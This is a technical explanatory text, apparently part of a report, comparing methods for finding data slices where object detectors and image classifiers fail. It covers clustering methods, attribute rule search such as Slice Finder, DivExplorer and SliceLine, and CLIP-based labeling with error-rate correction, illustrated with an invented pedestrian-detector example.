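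A trivial baseline that sorted samples by true label and prediction, without embeddings, also did surprisingly well. On everyday images, it beat Domino on slices where the model had learned to rely on an accompanying feature, such as the glasses. These correlation slices make up 706 of the 1,235 cases. The baseline probably did well on them because nearly all errors of one type belong to the planted slice, so listing the false alarms is enough to find it. Domino's advantage was clearest on slices that were rare in the training data or had poor labels, where it more than doubled the next-best method's score on everyday images.

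Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images of simple shapes, so that they would know all of a model's weaknesses, which is impossible with photographs. They trained models to recognise whether an image contains a square, but gave them wrong labels for certain combinations of shape, colour, size and texture. The models were right about 99% of the time outside these planted slices and almost never inside them. A slice discovery method gets credit for a slice only if it returns groups that each have at least 80% of their images in that slice and together cover at least 80% of it.

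The researchers repeated the test on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with planted slices such as "elephants with people" and both thresholds lowered to 50%. Yu and colleagues later compared the same methods with MCSD on 886 publicly available cases from Domino's benchmark. The results do not agree on which method is best:

| Method | SpotCheck, average share of slices found | COCO photographs, average share of slices found | Domino's benchmark, Precision@10 on rare slices |
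|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 0.29 |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 0.53 |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 0.18 |
| MCSD | Not tested | Not tested | 0.61 |

PlaneSpot comes first in two columns and last in the third. The tests measure different things, since SpotCheck and its COCO version require a method to cover a large part of the slice. The embeddings also affect the results. Plumb and colleagues attribute part of Domino's lead over Spotlight on photographs to CLIP, which was trained on photographs and probably handles artificial shapes less well. Each team's method also won that team's own comparison. A tester choosing a method for driving data can learn little from the ranking, especially because all these tests used classifiers rather than object detectors.

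The methods have some limitations in common. In both of Plumb and colleagues' tests, they found a smaller proportion of the slices when a model had several, and many failures came from merging separate slices into one. Narrowly defined slices were generally harder to find than broad ones. In SpotCheck, all methods also had more trouble with slices that depended on an object's position in the image. A pedestrian detector probably has many weaknesses at once, some narrow and some related to position, so all three difficulties would apply.

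The results also depended on settings that the researchers, unlike testers of a real detector, could tune because they knew the planted slices. Plumb and colleagues add that planted weaknesses may differ from those that arise naturally. Later methods, including the one in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), still rely on the two benchmarks.

### A first result on driving scenes

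MCSD needs only a loss for each sample, so it can also search the results of an object detector. Yu and colleagues trained the detector YOLOv7 on BDD100K and compared MCSD with Spotlight. They measured performance with average precision (AP), which combines misses and false alarms over all confidence thresholds, so a higher value is better:

| Object class | AP on all data | AP in Spotlight's slice | AP in MCSD's slice | Compactness, Spotlight | Compactness, MCSD |
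|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 71.4% | 57.3% | 53.8% | 2.05 | 6.60 |
| Traffic lights | 69.2% | 46.3% | 57.3% | 2.61 | 4.78 |

All the randomly drawn pictures from MCSD's two slices showed night scenes. This suggests that the method can find a recognisable condition in driving data without labels. But any tester would have suspected night scenes anyway, so the experiment does not show that MCSD can find an unexpected weakness.

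MCSD's higher compactness is weak evidence that it is the better method, because MCSD maximises compactness. For traffic lights, Spotlight found a slice with much poorer performance than MCSD's. Yu and colleagues accept this because they value coherence more and only require a slice to be clearly worse than average. That preference is less obviously right for a safety analysis, because a messy slice with an AP of 46.3% may contain a serious weakness that a tester could isolate with a further search.

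### Clustering only the errors

A detector's correct results usually far outnumber its errors, so it is tempting to leave them out of the search. VISLIX, the tool by Yan and colleagues, does this in five steps:

1. It takes only the misses and false alarms, with embeddings that cover each object and its surroundings, and compresses these to ten dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to preserve which points are neighbours.
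2. It searches the compressed data for dense groups with HDBSCAN. This clustering algorithm determines the number of groups itself and leaves isolated errors unassigned.
3. For each group, it returns to the full embeddings, measures how far every error is from the nearest other error in the group, and averages these distances.
4. It adds each correct detection that is closer to the nearest error in the group than this average.
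5. It calculates recall and precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, for the enlarged group.

Yan and colleagues tested VISLIX on detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs. The car detector made 752 correct detections, 186 false alarms and 209 misses, and VISLIX formed 13 slices from these. One slice contained errors at airports, another contained errors involving buses, and a third contained errors involving motorcycles and had a precision of only 0.12. Others contained cars overlapping in the street, or cars at exhibitions with their bonnets open. The slices averaged at most about 30 errors each, since there were 395 errors and some were unassigned.

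Six engineers and researchers who worked on driver assistance or automated driving tried the tool. They had 6.7 years of experience on average, and none had helped develop it. Each received a ten-minute introduction, explored the slices of two detectors for half an hour while thinking aloud, and filled in a questionnaire. They found the tool easy to use, and one praised the visual and semantic consistency of the slices. Two complained that the automatic explanations could be superficial.

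One expert looking at the map of the person detector's errors noticed a dense area that the algorithm had not marked as a slice. He selected it by hand and found many pictures of people with horses. Precision in that area was 0.32. A person looking at the map can therefore find groups that the clustering missed, at least when the compressed map keeps them together.

The team then selected training images similar to eight of the person detector's slices and trained the detector on them for one more round. Its average precision rose from 75.4% to 78.8% or 78.5%, depending on how they selected the images. Another round with the original training data lowered it to 72.7%. The experts' approval is weaker evidence that the slices are useful than this gain is, because the study had no comparison group working with a simpler tool. But the researchers seem to have measured the gain on the same validation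 images in which the experts had found the slices, so it might be smaller on new images.

The VISLIX researchers also ran ConceptSlicer, an older system that searches combinations of objects recognised in the image. After they removed inconsistent slices and merged overlapping ones, three remained for the car detector, matching VISLIX's aeroplane, bus and motorcycle slices. The agreement between two different methods makes these groups more credible. VISLIX also found slices that ConceptSlicer had no suitable concept for, such as the exhibitions, but there was no list of true weaknesses to check them against.

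### How added hits change the error rate

The error rate of a group found among errors alone depends on how many similar objects the model got right, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. Suppose a method finds a group of 120 missed pedestrians. The miss rate then depends on the number of hits that the tester adds:

| Rule for adding hits | Misses | Hits added | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
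| Strict | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Medium | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| Loose | 120 | 480 | 20% |

The detector and the misses are the same in all three rows.

VISLIX's rule probably makes slices look worse than they are. If hits and misses are mixed evenly throughout a region, a typical hit is about as far from the nearest miss as the misses are from each other. The rule leaves out hits that lie farther away than the average distance, which would be roughly half of them. In a region with 120 misses and 180 hits, it would add only about 90 hits and give a miss rate of 57% instead of 40%. Real embeddings are less regular, so the error could be larger or smaller.

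One of the experts searched for cars in snow and adjusted the search until it had five false alarms and eight misses. VISLIX gave a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections (3/8 and 3/11). One more or one fewer correct detection would change both figures considerably.

Clustering only errors also favours common situations. A detector that misses 5% of 3,000 pedestrians on ordinary pavements makes 150 errors, more than the 120 in the group above. An algorithm that looks for many similar errors could report the pavements first, even though the detector may do better there than elsewhere.

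Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) nevertheless see an advantage in using only errors. Their method, *CB-SLICE*, requires a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then derives its answer from them. The method groups misclassified images by these concept predictions. On four datasets, with one way of training the classifier, CB-SLICE reached a Precision@10 of 0.83 to 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino. None of the datasets came from driving, and the method needs concept annotations that cover the causes of failure.

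Konforti and colleagues think CB-SLICE did better because correctly classified samples could not interfere with it. They may be right, but the score does not measure the error rate. In one dataset, a planted slice consists of land birds photographed over water. The classifier identified about 80% of them correctly, so the slice has an error rate of about 20%, while a cluster containing only its errors has a rate of 100%.

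Methods that search all samples can suffer from a milder form of the same problem. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right about 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% creates the impression that the model always fails on such pictures. Whether this can happen depends on what determines membership:

| Method | What determines membership | Effect of a sample's own result |
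|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Distance from the centre | None directly; results only guide the choice of centre and radius |
| Domino | Embedding, true label and prediction | Errors move into clusters with many errors |
| PlaneSpot | Position on the map and confidence | Low confidence draws samples together |
| MCSD | Links to neighbours and loss | Of two similar samples, the one with the higher loss is more likely to be included |
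| VISLIX | Density of errors, then distance for correct detections | Errors form the slice, and hits join later |
| CB-SLICE | Concept predictions of misclassified samples | Only errors can belong |

Even Spotlight may group misses together simply because they are misses. In the experiments by d'Eon and colleagues, it used embeddings from the model under test, which can depend on whether that model recognised the object. Embeddings from a separate image-text model avoid this dependence.

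### Clustering everything and looking at the errors afterwards

The cleanest solution is to ignore the model's results during clustering. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, groups all test images with UMAP and HDBSCAN, then calculates how often the model was right in each group.

An embedding of a whole image mostly reflects its main object, so ordinary clustering would simply separate one kind of object from another. To bring out the surroundings, the researchers subtract the average embedding of the image's class:

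residual = embedding of the image − average embedding of its class

If the average embedding of a class captures what all its images share, subtracting it from an image's embedding leaves a residual that mainly describes the rest, such as background, lighting and viewpoint. This works only if the class appears in varied surroundings. If every picture of a vehicle shows it in snow, the snow becomes part of the class average, and the subtraction removes it.

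The first test used photographs of 93 dog breeds and a classifier that was 90% accurate. Before the subtraction, the embeddings were mostly grouped by breed. Afterwards the breeds were mixed, and the algorithm found nine groups, including puppies, dogs in snow and dogs lying on furniture. But it left 469 of the 887 test images (53%) unassigned. The classifier was 91% accurate on these, so they were not especially difficult, but the algorithm would have missed any subset of them on which the classifier did poorly.

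The weakest group contained only 14 images, mostly of dogs against cluttered backgrounds, and the classifier got four of them wrong, an accuracy of 71%. If it had its average accuracy on this group, we would expect one or two errors, and the probability of four or more would be about 4%. Since the researchers looked at nine groups, chance is a plausible explanation.

A second test used images with artificial snow, rain, motion blur or black areas, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 38%. The method formed three groups: one for snow and rain, one for motion blur and a type of blackout, and one made up almost entirely of images with black bars. It detected even slight changes to the images but did not separate all the causes. An engineer would want to distinguish motion blur from a partly black image, because the blur may come from a long exposure and the black area from a blocked lens.

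The military images are a closer parallel to driving data because many of them were cut out of video. In a set of 289 vehicles from three videos, the groups largely matched the videos. The group with the lowest accuracy, 44%, corresponded almost entirely to one low-quality video, on which accuracy was already known to be 45%. When Alblas and colleagues combined three datasets totaling 2,197 images, they got 22 groups, most of which came from a single dataset.

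Recordings from a test vehicle have the same problem. Images from one drive share the camera, the weather and often the street, so clustering may simply group the images by drive. Subtracting the class average does not help when the search covers only pedestrians, because it shifts every embedding by the same vector and so leaves the distances between them and the clusters unchanged.

Alblas and colleagues suggest subtracting the average of each video instead. For driving, this would mean subtracting the average of each drive, which could reveal differences between people on the same street. But if an entire drive took place at night in the rain, the average contains both darkness and rain, so subtracting it removes much of what the testers wanted to find. They can run the search with and without the subtraction and compare the results.

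### A cluster from the invented detector

The testers of the invented detector embed all 10,000 pedestrians in the discovery half with a separate image-text model. They cluster hits and misses together without using the results, and then calculate the miss rate in each cluster. One cluster stands out:

| Group in the discovery half | Pedestrians | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster found by the search | 300 | 120 | 40% |
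| Everyone else | 9,700 | 880 | 9.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The cluster contains 3% of the pedestrians but 12% of the misses. The clustering grouped its 120 misses and 180 hits by image similarity, without using the detection results, so the 40% miss rate does not depend on a later rule for adding hits. That rate may still be too high, because the testers picked this cluster for its poor result.

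The testers look at the pictures and find that most of the 300 people are wearing dark clothing on wet roads at night. Some wear light colours, and a few are on dry roads. The clustering algorithm grouped them by overall similarity, so the testers cannot tell from the cluster which of the three properties matters. They also don't know how many other pedestrians in dark clothing on wet roads at night ended up in different clusters, where the detector may have found them without difficulty.

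## Finding slices by searching rules over attributes

Rule search starts from a table of attributes and looks for rules, such as "night AND wet road", that pick out groups of pedestrians with a high miss rate. Each rule describes the group it picks out, whereas clustering gives the testers a group of pictures with no description.

The approach predates slice discovery. Data miners call it subgroup discovery and use it to find groups in which some quantity is unusual, such as patients who respond poorly to a treatment. In slice discovery, that quantity is the model's error. *Identifying Consistent Statements about Numerical Data with Dispersion-Corrected Subgroup Discovery* (Boley, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2017) cites Klösgen's 1996 work, Wrobel's 1997 search algorithm and a 2015 survey by Atzmueller.

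### Combining size with deviation from the average

Like Spotlight without its minimum size, a search for the highest miss rate alone could end at a single missed pedestrian. Subgroup discovery therefore ranks rules by a quality measure that also rewards size. Proença, Grünwald and colleagues (2021), in *Robust subgroup discovery*, give the general form, which for misses becomes

quality = (|S| / n)^p × (miss rate in S − overall miss rate)

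Here |S| is the number of pedestrians in the slice and n is the number in the whole table. The exponent p lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much slice size counts. At p = 1 the formula is weighted relative accuracy, a common choice.

Take two slices from the discovery half of the invented example. Slice A has 300 pedestrians and a miss rate of 40%, like the cluster found earlier. Slice B is much broader, with 2,000 pedestrians and a miss rate of 16%. The overall miss rate is 10%, so at p = 1

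A: 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.009

B: 0.20 × 0.06 = 0.012

At p = 1, the measure ranks slices by excess misses, meaning misses beyond what the slice would have at the average rate. B has 120 and A has 90, so B ranks above A. At p = 0.5, A ranks above B, with scores of 0.052 and 0.027. The order changes at p ≈ 0.85, and the testers can't determine from the data which side of that value to choose.

Boley and colleagues raise a different objection, which matters when the error is continuous, such as 1 − IoU. The usual measures depend only on a slice's size and average error, so they can favour a large slice where a few extreme errors raise the average but many members are unremarkable. They therefore reward slices whose errors are close together. This adds little when each object is simply detected or missed, because the miss rate already determines the proportion of each.

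### The lattice of rules and how to prune it

The possible rules form a lattice, a network arranged by number of conditions. The whole dataset is at the top, rules with one condition are on the next level, and rules with two conditions are below those. "Night AND wet road" has two parents, "night" and "wet road". If attribute j has dⱼ values, the number of rules is

(d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) … (dₘ + 1) − 1

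because each attribute either takes one of its values or stays out of the rule. Nine attributes with two values each gave 162 rules of up to two conditions. Without a limit on length they give 19,682. Ten attributes with four values give almost 9.8 million, and twenty give about 95 trillion.

A complete search is still often possible because adding a condition to a rule never increases the number of pedestrians or misses it covers. If "heavy rain" covers 60 pedestrians and the minimum size is 100, the search can discard that rule and every longer rule that contains it.

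The miss rate can rise or fall when a condition is added, so it offers no such shortcut. But the search can calculate the best score that any longer version of a rule could reach, which would occur if the extra conditions removed every hit and kept every miss. With weighted relative accuracy, extending a rule with m misses can give a score of at most m/10,000 × 0.9. Once the search has found slice B, which scores 0.012, it can drop every rule with 133 or fewer misses, along with all longer versions of that rule. Slice A has 120 misses, so adding conditions to A cannot produce a rule that scores higher than B.

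Boley and colleagues call such a bound an optimistic estimator and the search that uses it branch-and-bound. A tighter bound saves more work. If the bound were based only on the number of pedestrians, it would have to cover the case where all 300 people in A were missed. That would give a score of 0.027, and the search would have to continue below A.

A faster alternative, beam search, extends only a fixed number of the best rules at each level. It can miss a combination of conditions that look harmless separately. Boley and colleagues point out that such shortcuts also cannot show that no strong subgroup exists. To state that no rule matching at least 100 pedestrians has a miss rate above 30% in the test data, a safety team would need a search that checks or safely rules out every candidate.

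### Slice Finder stops at broad rules

Slice Finder, the tool described by Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, compares a slice with everything outside it. Its measure is the effect size, the difference in average loss relative to how much the losses vary:

effect size = √2 × (mean loss in S − mean loss outside S) / √(variance in S + variance outside S)

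By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The search proceeds level by level:

1. It calculates the effect size of every rule with one condition.
2. It takes the rules that reach a threshold T, largest slice first, and tests whether the difference could be due to chance.
3. It reports the rules that pass and does not extend them any further.
4. It adds one condition to each of the other rules and repeats the process until it has found the requested number of slices.

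Short rules therefore always come first. Chung and colleagues prefer them because they are easier to understand and usually cover more data.

They tried the tool on a classifier that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The first slice contained 14,065 married people, nearly half of the dataset, with an effect size of 0.58. The second and third slices were husbands and wives, presumably almost the same people as in the first. Proença and colleagues list this redundancy among the main weaknesses of searches that simply return the top-ranked rules.

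A decision tree avoids overlap because it splits the data into separate parts, but its slices can need many conditions and contain few examples. Chung and colleagues' tree also found the married people first, but its second slice needed four conditions and contained seven people. A rule is hard to understand if its attributes are. On credit card transactions, the rules took forms such as "V14 between −3.69 and −1.00" because the bank data had anonymised column names.

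Stopping at the first sufficiently bad rule can also hide the real source of the errors. In *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis built a table of 50,000 rows with ten yes-or-no attributes. A classifier failed on half of the rows where attributes a, b and c were all equal. Slice Finder stopped after returning the six rules that set two of these attributes to the same value, such as "a = 1 AND b = 1". These rules are incomplete, because the third attribute must match as well. With the threshold raised to 1.65, Slice Finder found the two correct rules, but a tester with a real model would not know to choose that value.

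### DivExplorer examines every sufficiently large slice

DivExplorer, a tool by Pastor and colleagues, uses frequent itemset mining, which finds all combinations of attribute values that occur in at least a given share of the rows. As it counts the rows that match each combination, it also counts the errors and correct results in those rows. It then calculates the divergence, which is the slice's error rate minus the overall error rate.

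The output lists every rule above the minimum size, with its divergence. With a minimum of 1% of the rows, the search took less than 20 seconds on five of six datasets and less than 150 seconds on the sixth. The largest dataset had 50,000 rows, five times as many as the discovery half of the invented example.

A complete list of rules is long and contains many near-duplicates. On census data, DivExplorer returned 4,534 rules. One of the worst, "married, professional, white, no capital gains", had a false-positive rate 46.9 percentage points above average, but the rate for "married, professional" alone was already 43.4 points above. After Pastor and colleagues removed rules containing a condition that changed the difference from average by no more than five points, 40 remained.

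The full list also makes it possible to calculate how much each condition in a rule contributes to the rise in errors. DivExplorer uses the Shapley value, which averages what each condition adds over all orders in which the conditions could be combined. Suppose "night" raises the miss rate by 4 points, "wet road" by 2, and both together by 12. Night adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if second, an average of 7. Wet road adds 2 if it comes first and 8 if second, an average of 5. The two contributions sum to 12. If two conditions always occur together, they get equal contributions, even if only one of them affects the miss rate.

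Adding a condition to a rule can bring a bad slice's performance close to average. In data from COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the false-positive rate for African-American men was 6.2 points above average, but for those without prior convictions the difference was only 0.9 points. Similarly, a detector might do badly at night but not on well-lit streets, which engineers would want to know before treating all night driving alike. Slice Finder would not search for narrower rules within "night" if that rule had already passed its tests.

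Pastor and colleagues also asked 35 computer science students to find a bias planted in a classifier trained on the COMPAS data. With DivExplorer's output, 89% named the affected group fully or partly, compared with 20% of those who saw only examples of correct and incorrect predictions. Most of the students given Slice Finder's output, which was produced with default settings, named only part of the affected group. The students were split into four groups, so each percentage is based on about nine people.

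### SliceLine's score and its weight

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, also search completely but return only the slices with the highest scores. The score is

score = a × (relative error − 1) − (1 − a) × (n/|S| − 1)

The relative error is the slice's error rate divided by the overall error rate. The first part of the score rises with the slice's error rate, the second part lowers the score of small slices, and the weight a sets the balance between them. The whole dataset always scores 0. SliceLine returns only slices that score above 0 and reach a minimum size, by default the larger of 32 rows and 1% of the dataset.

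For each candidate, SliceLine takes the smallest size and the fewest errors among its parents, calculates the highest score still possible, and discards the candidate if that score cannot beat the slices found so far. It checks the remaining candidates together by matrix multiplication. In a table of 192 million advertising records, only 209 of about 76 million possible attribute values were common enough to reach the minimum size. Searching this table for rules with up to six conditions took less than 45 minutes on a computer cluster.

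Correlated attributes are harder to handle than table size. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to limit rules to three or four conditions on several datasets because some columns were so closely related that even long rules covered many rows. A table of driving data would probably have this problem too, since darkness, headlights and long camera exposures tend to occur together.

### How the score decides what is found

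Slices A and B show how much depends on the choice of score:

| Score | Slice A: 300 pedestrians, 40% missed | Slice B: 2,000 pedestrians, 16% missed | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size share × excess error | 0.009 | 0.012 | B |
| DivExplorer's divergence | 0.30 | 0.06 | A |
| Slice Finder's effect size | 0.77 | 0.23 | A |
| SliceLine, a = 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.37 | A |
| SliceLine, a = 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.14 | B |
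| SliceLine, a = 0.60 | −11.1 | −1.2 | Neither is returned |

At a = 0.95, the weight Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments, slice A scores 0.95 × (4 − 1) − 0.05 × (33.3 − 1) = 1.23. At a = 0.90, its score is negative, so SliceLine would no longer report the slice, even though the detector misses four in ten people in it.

The documentation page SliceLine's *Slicefinder* lists 0.60 as the default in a Python version of the tool. Under the formula, a slice at this weight scores above 0 only if it contains more than two thirds of all errors. At a = 0.5, the default in Sagadeeva and Boehm's description of the algorithm, no slice can score above 0. A tester who leaves the weight unchanged could therefore get an empty list and wrongly conclude that the detector has no weak slices.

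Slice Finder's ranking depends on more than effect size. At T = 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, only A qualifies. At T = 0.2, both qualify, and Slice Finder ranks the shorter rule first. If A were a narrower version of B, Slice Finder would report B and never examine A.

Both orders are valid. B accounts for more excess misses, so improving performance on it could reduce the overall miss rate more. A is more dangerous to each person in it, and its smaller size may make it easier to exclude from the ODD. The testers should choose the score that fits their decision before they see the results. They can also run the search with several scores and keep every slice that ranks high on any of them.

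### Attributes without hand labels

The tests of Slice Finder, DivExplorer and SliceLine all used tables whose columns already existed. For camera recordings, testers can fill many columns without looking at a single image:

| Source | Possible attributes | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle log | Speed, wipers, headlights, camera exposure | A setting may lag behind the condition |
| Position and map | Road type, speed limit, distance to a crossing | The map may be out of date |
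| Position and clock | Height and direction of the sun | Clouds and buildings may block it |
| Weather records | Rain, fog, temperature | The nearest station may be far away |
| Simulator | Every setting used to create the scene | Only what the simulator can represent |

Attributes from the first four sources are inexpensive, and the vehicle can usually obtain them while driving, so a rule based on them is easier to turn into an operating condition. However, they describe the scene and not the person, so they have the same drawback as embeddings of whole images. Box annotations add each person's size and position in the image, and vision-language models can add properties such as clothing.

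Numerical attributes need to be divided into ranges, such as "sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon". Pastor and colleagues show that dividing a range more finely cannot hide a weakness. The error rate of a broad range is a weighted average of the rates in its parts, so at least one part differs from the overall average by at least as much as the whole range does. However, that part may be smaller than the minimum size.

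### Turning failure clusters into simulator rules

Clustering and rule search can also be combined. A group at the University of Luxembourg developed three related methods for networks in vehicles. The first is HUDD (*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, 2020). For each image the network got wrong, HUDD calculates heatmaps that show how much each internal neuron contributed to the output, then groups images with similar heatmaps. Engineers look at a few images from each group to work out what caused the errors. HUDD also assigns new, unlabelled images to the groups so that engineers can label the most useful ones for retraining.

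HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, and comparing heatmaps takes a lot of computation when a layer has thousands of neurons. SAFE, the method in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), instead groups the failures by features from a network trained for another task. Neither method describes the groups, so an engineer might notice that all the faces in a group are turned to the left but overlook that the light also comes from one side.

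The third method, SEDE, produces the description automatically. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, start with HUDD's groups of real images and use a simulator to create similar ones. Since they know every setting of the simulator, each new image comes with a complete row of attributes. For each group, SEDE runs three searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the settings and keeps the best results:

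1. The first search looks for varied simulated images whose heatmaps fall within the group.
2. The second looks for an image close to each of these on which the network fails.
3. The third looks for an image close to each failure that the network gets right.

A rule-learning algorithm then finds the settings that separate the failures from the correct results. One rule predicts an error if the head is turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees. The pairs from the second and third searches are useful here because they lie on either side of the border between success and failure. But the rules leave out any property that both sides share. If the network fails only on people looking up, and all the similar correct images also show people looking up, the rule will not include looking up as a condition. SEDE therefore adds the range that each missing setting takes among the failures, which makes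 the rules more complete but longer.

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on three networks that observe the driver rather than the road. Two classify head position, and the third locates 27 points on the face. The simulators had 13 and 23 settings. HUDD formed 31 groups of failures. SEDE could reproduce 27 of them in the simulator, but it found no simulated failures for one of those 27. In 25 of the remaining 26 groups, at least one setting varied over 80% less than in random images, so the generated images had something in common.

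According to Fahmy and colleagues, accuracy dropped by up to 80% in the regions the rules described, and retraining on images from these regions raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. The real images for the head-position networks came from only two people, one for training and one for testing, so some of the failures may reflect one person's appearance. The searches took an average of 80 hours per group with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the more detailed one. A street scene has many more settings than a face, so applying SEDE to pedestrian detection would probably take longer.

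### Properties nobody recorded

The main limit of rule search is that a rule can only use properties recorded in the table, however thorough the search. The group for which SEDE found no failures is an example. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the cause was jewellery, which their simulator could not draw.

When no attribute records the cause of a weakness, the search sometimes still finds the weakness, but with a lower miss rate and described by other attributes. Suppose that on wet roads at night a detector misses 60% of the people in dark clothing and 10% of everyone else, and that one person in five wears dark clothing. Without a clothing attribute, the search finds only "night AND wet road", with a miss rate of 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. Engineers would probably blame reflections from the road and collect more pictures of wet streets, although the detector has no particular difficulty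 with most people there. If dark clothing were equally common in every recorded condition and caused the same problem in all of them, no rule would stand out.

The testers of the invented detector are in this position. They can calculate which recordings were made at night from the position and clock, and estimate whether the road was wet from weather records and wiper settings, but they can't determine from the logs what a pedestrian was wearing. They could add more attributes, but each new one with four values multiplies both the number of possible rules and the number of slices that can look bad by chance by about five.

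## Generating attributes and failure hypotheses with vision-language models

Vision-language models can use the images to fill in attributes that vehicle logs lack, such as what pedestrians are wearing. In the Systematic Weakness Detector, people choose the attributes and a model only assigns their values. In HiBug2, a language model also chooses the attributes, and in GH-ESD it writes complete failure hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Giving the model more of these tasks leaves less work for the tester but makes the result depend more on the model's mistakes and omissions.

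### How CLIP labels a pedestrian

Gannamaneni and colleagues took the properties for the Systematic Weakness Detector from a published list of pedestrian characteristics meant for defining ODDs. They used gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour and image blur. They added bounding-box size, occlusion where the dataset recorded it, and, for railway images, whether the person is a construction worker.

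CLIP, the image-text model that Domino also uses, assigns most of the values. Its image network and text network were trained together on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. To label a pedestrian's age, the method compares the embedding of the cropped picture with those of two phrases, such as "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person", and chooses the closer one. CLIP needs no additional training for this.

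The wording of the sentences affects the labels. *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2023) compared a single sentence per attribute value with a set of variants that replaced "person" with words such as "man", "lady" or "guy". On portraits of celebrities, the variants gave better labels for almost every attribute. Pedestrians in street scenes were harder to label because of poor light, complex poses and occlusion.

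Once the table is full, SliceLine searches it for rules with up to two conditions. However, some people are labeled with a property they do not have, and some who have it carry the opposite label. The error rate SliceLine computes for a label therefore mixes people who have the property with people who do not.

### Correcting the error rate for wrong labels

Suppose CLIP labels each pedestrian as wearing dark clothing or not. Let a be the detector's error rate on pedestrians who really wear dark clothing, and b its error rate on the rest. The tester wants to know a, but can only observe o₁, the error rate on pedestrians labeled as wearing dark clothing, and o₀, the error rate on those labeled as not wearing it.

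The correction also needs the precision of both labels. Let p be the share of people labelled "dark clothing" who really wear it, and q the share of people labelled "not dark" who really don't. If CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, then

o₁ = p·a + (1 − p)·b

o₀ = (1 − q)·a + q·b

Multiplying the first equation by q and the second by (1 − p), then subtracting, removes b and leaves

a = (q·o₁ − (1 − p)·o₀) / (p + q − 1)

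For example, let the observed error rates be 0.20 and 0.08, and the precisions 0.70 and 0.95. Then

a = (0.95 × 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.08) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.166 / 0.65 ≈ 0.255

The corrected error rate is 25.5%, higher than the observed 20%, because three in ten people with the label were mislabeled and the detector found most of them. The same equations give b ≈ 7.1%.

People estimate each label's precision by checking 60 randomly drawn crops. With a sample this small, a true precision of 0.70 could easily be estimated as 0.64 or 0.76, which would move the corrected error rate to about 27% or 24%. For rules with two conditions, Gannamaneni and colleagues considered checking every combination too laborious, so they multiply the precisions of the separate labels.

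The method runs SliceLine once on the observed error rates and once on the corrected ones. It then merges the two lists of slices, removes duplicates and discards those whose labels are too poor to correct.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested this on an artificial table with 200,000 rows and nine binary attributes, whose labels they corrupted to imitate CLIP's mistakes. About 30 of the 162 possible slices were weak. With good labels, the search found nearly all of them, with or without the correction. With very poor labels, the uncorrected search found only a few, while the merged list contained most of them along with some false ones. The corrected error rates were either close to the true ones or too high, which the researchers consider safer than too low. But because they corrupted the labels at random, the test satisfied the correction's assumption that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to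 the model's errors.

### When the correction breaks down

One problem is visible in the denominator. Subtracting b from a gives

a − b = (o₁ − o₀) / (p + q − 1)

so the correction stretches the observed difference. With precisions of 0.70 and 0.95, it makes the difference about one and a half times as large. With precisions of 0.55 and 0.55, it makes it ten times as large, along with any random fluctuation in it. If the precisions add up to 1, the labels contain no information about the property and the formula divides by zero.

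The other problem is harder to notice. A dark, blurred or half-hidden pedestrian is difficult for CLIP to label and also difficult for the detector to find, so their mistakes tend to fall on the same people. Take 1,000 people labelled "dark clothing" and 2,000 labelled "not dark", with the same observed error rates and precisions as before. This time, the detector misses 40% of the people CLIP labelled wrongly:

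| Group | People | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dark, really dark | 700 | 80 |
| Labelled dark, really not | 300 | 120 |
| Labelled not dark, really dark | 100 | 40 |
| Labelled not dark, really not | 1,900 | 120 |

The observed error rates are still 20% and 8%, so the formula still gives 25.5%. But the detector misses only 120 of the 800 people who really wear dark clothing, or 15%, so the correction has moved the estimate away from the true value.

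Gannamaneni and colleagues found in their experiments that the two kinds of mistakes are not always independent. They derived extra terms that would make the formula exact, but left them out because estimating them would take a lot of manual work.

### A comparison on annotated portraits

The researchers tested the method on real images from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits with 40 human-annotated attributes. The model under test was an image classifier that should label every portrait "person". It did so for 94.4% of them and often labeled the rest "artifact". The researchers ran SliceLine on the human annotations to get a reference list of weak slices.

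All of the method's top seven slices involved hats, and they included the top six slices from the reference list. For women with hats, the observed error rate was 38%, the corrected rate 61% and the true rate 69%. For people with hats and no beard, the true rate was 51%, and the observed and corrected rates of 33% and 69% were equally far from it. The corrected rate was closer to the true rate than the observed rate was in five of the seven slices, but it was too high in six. The method rejected the top slice from the uncorrected search, "hat and pale skin", because CLIP's labels for pale skin were so poor.

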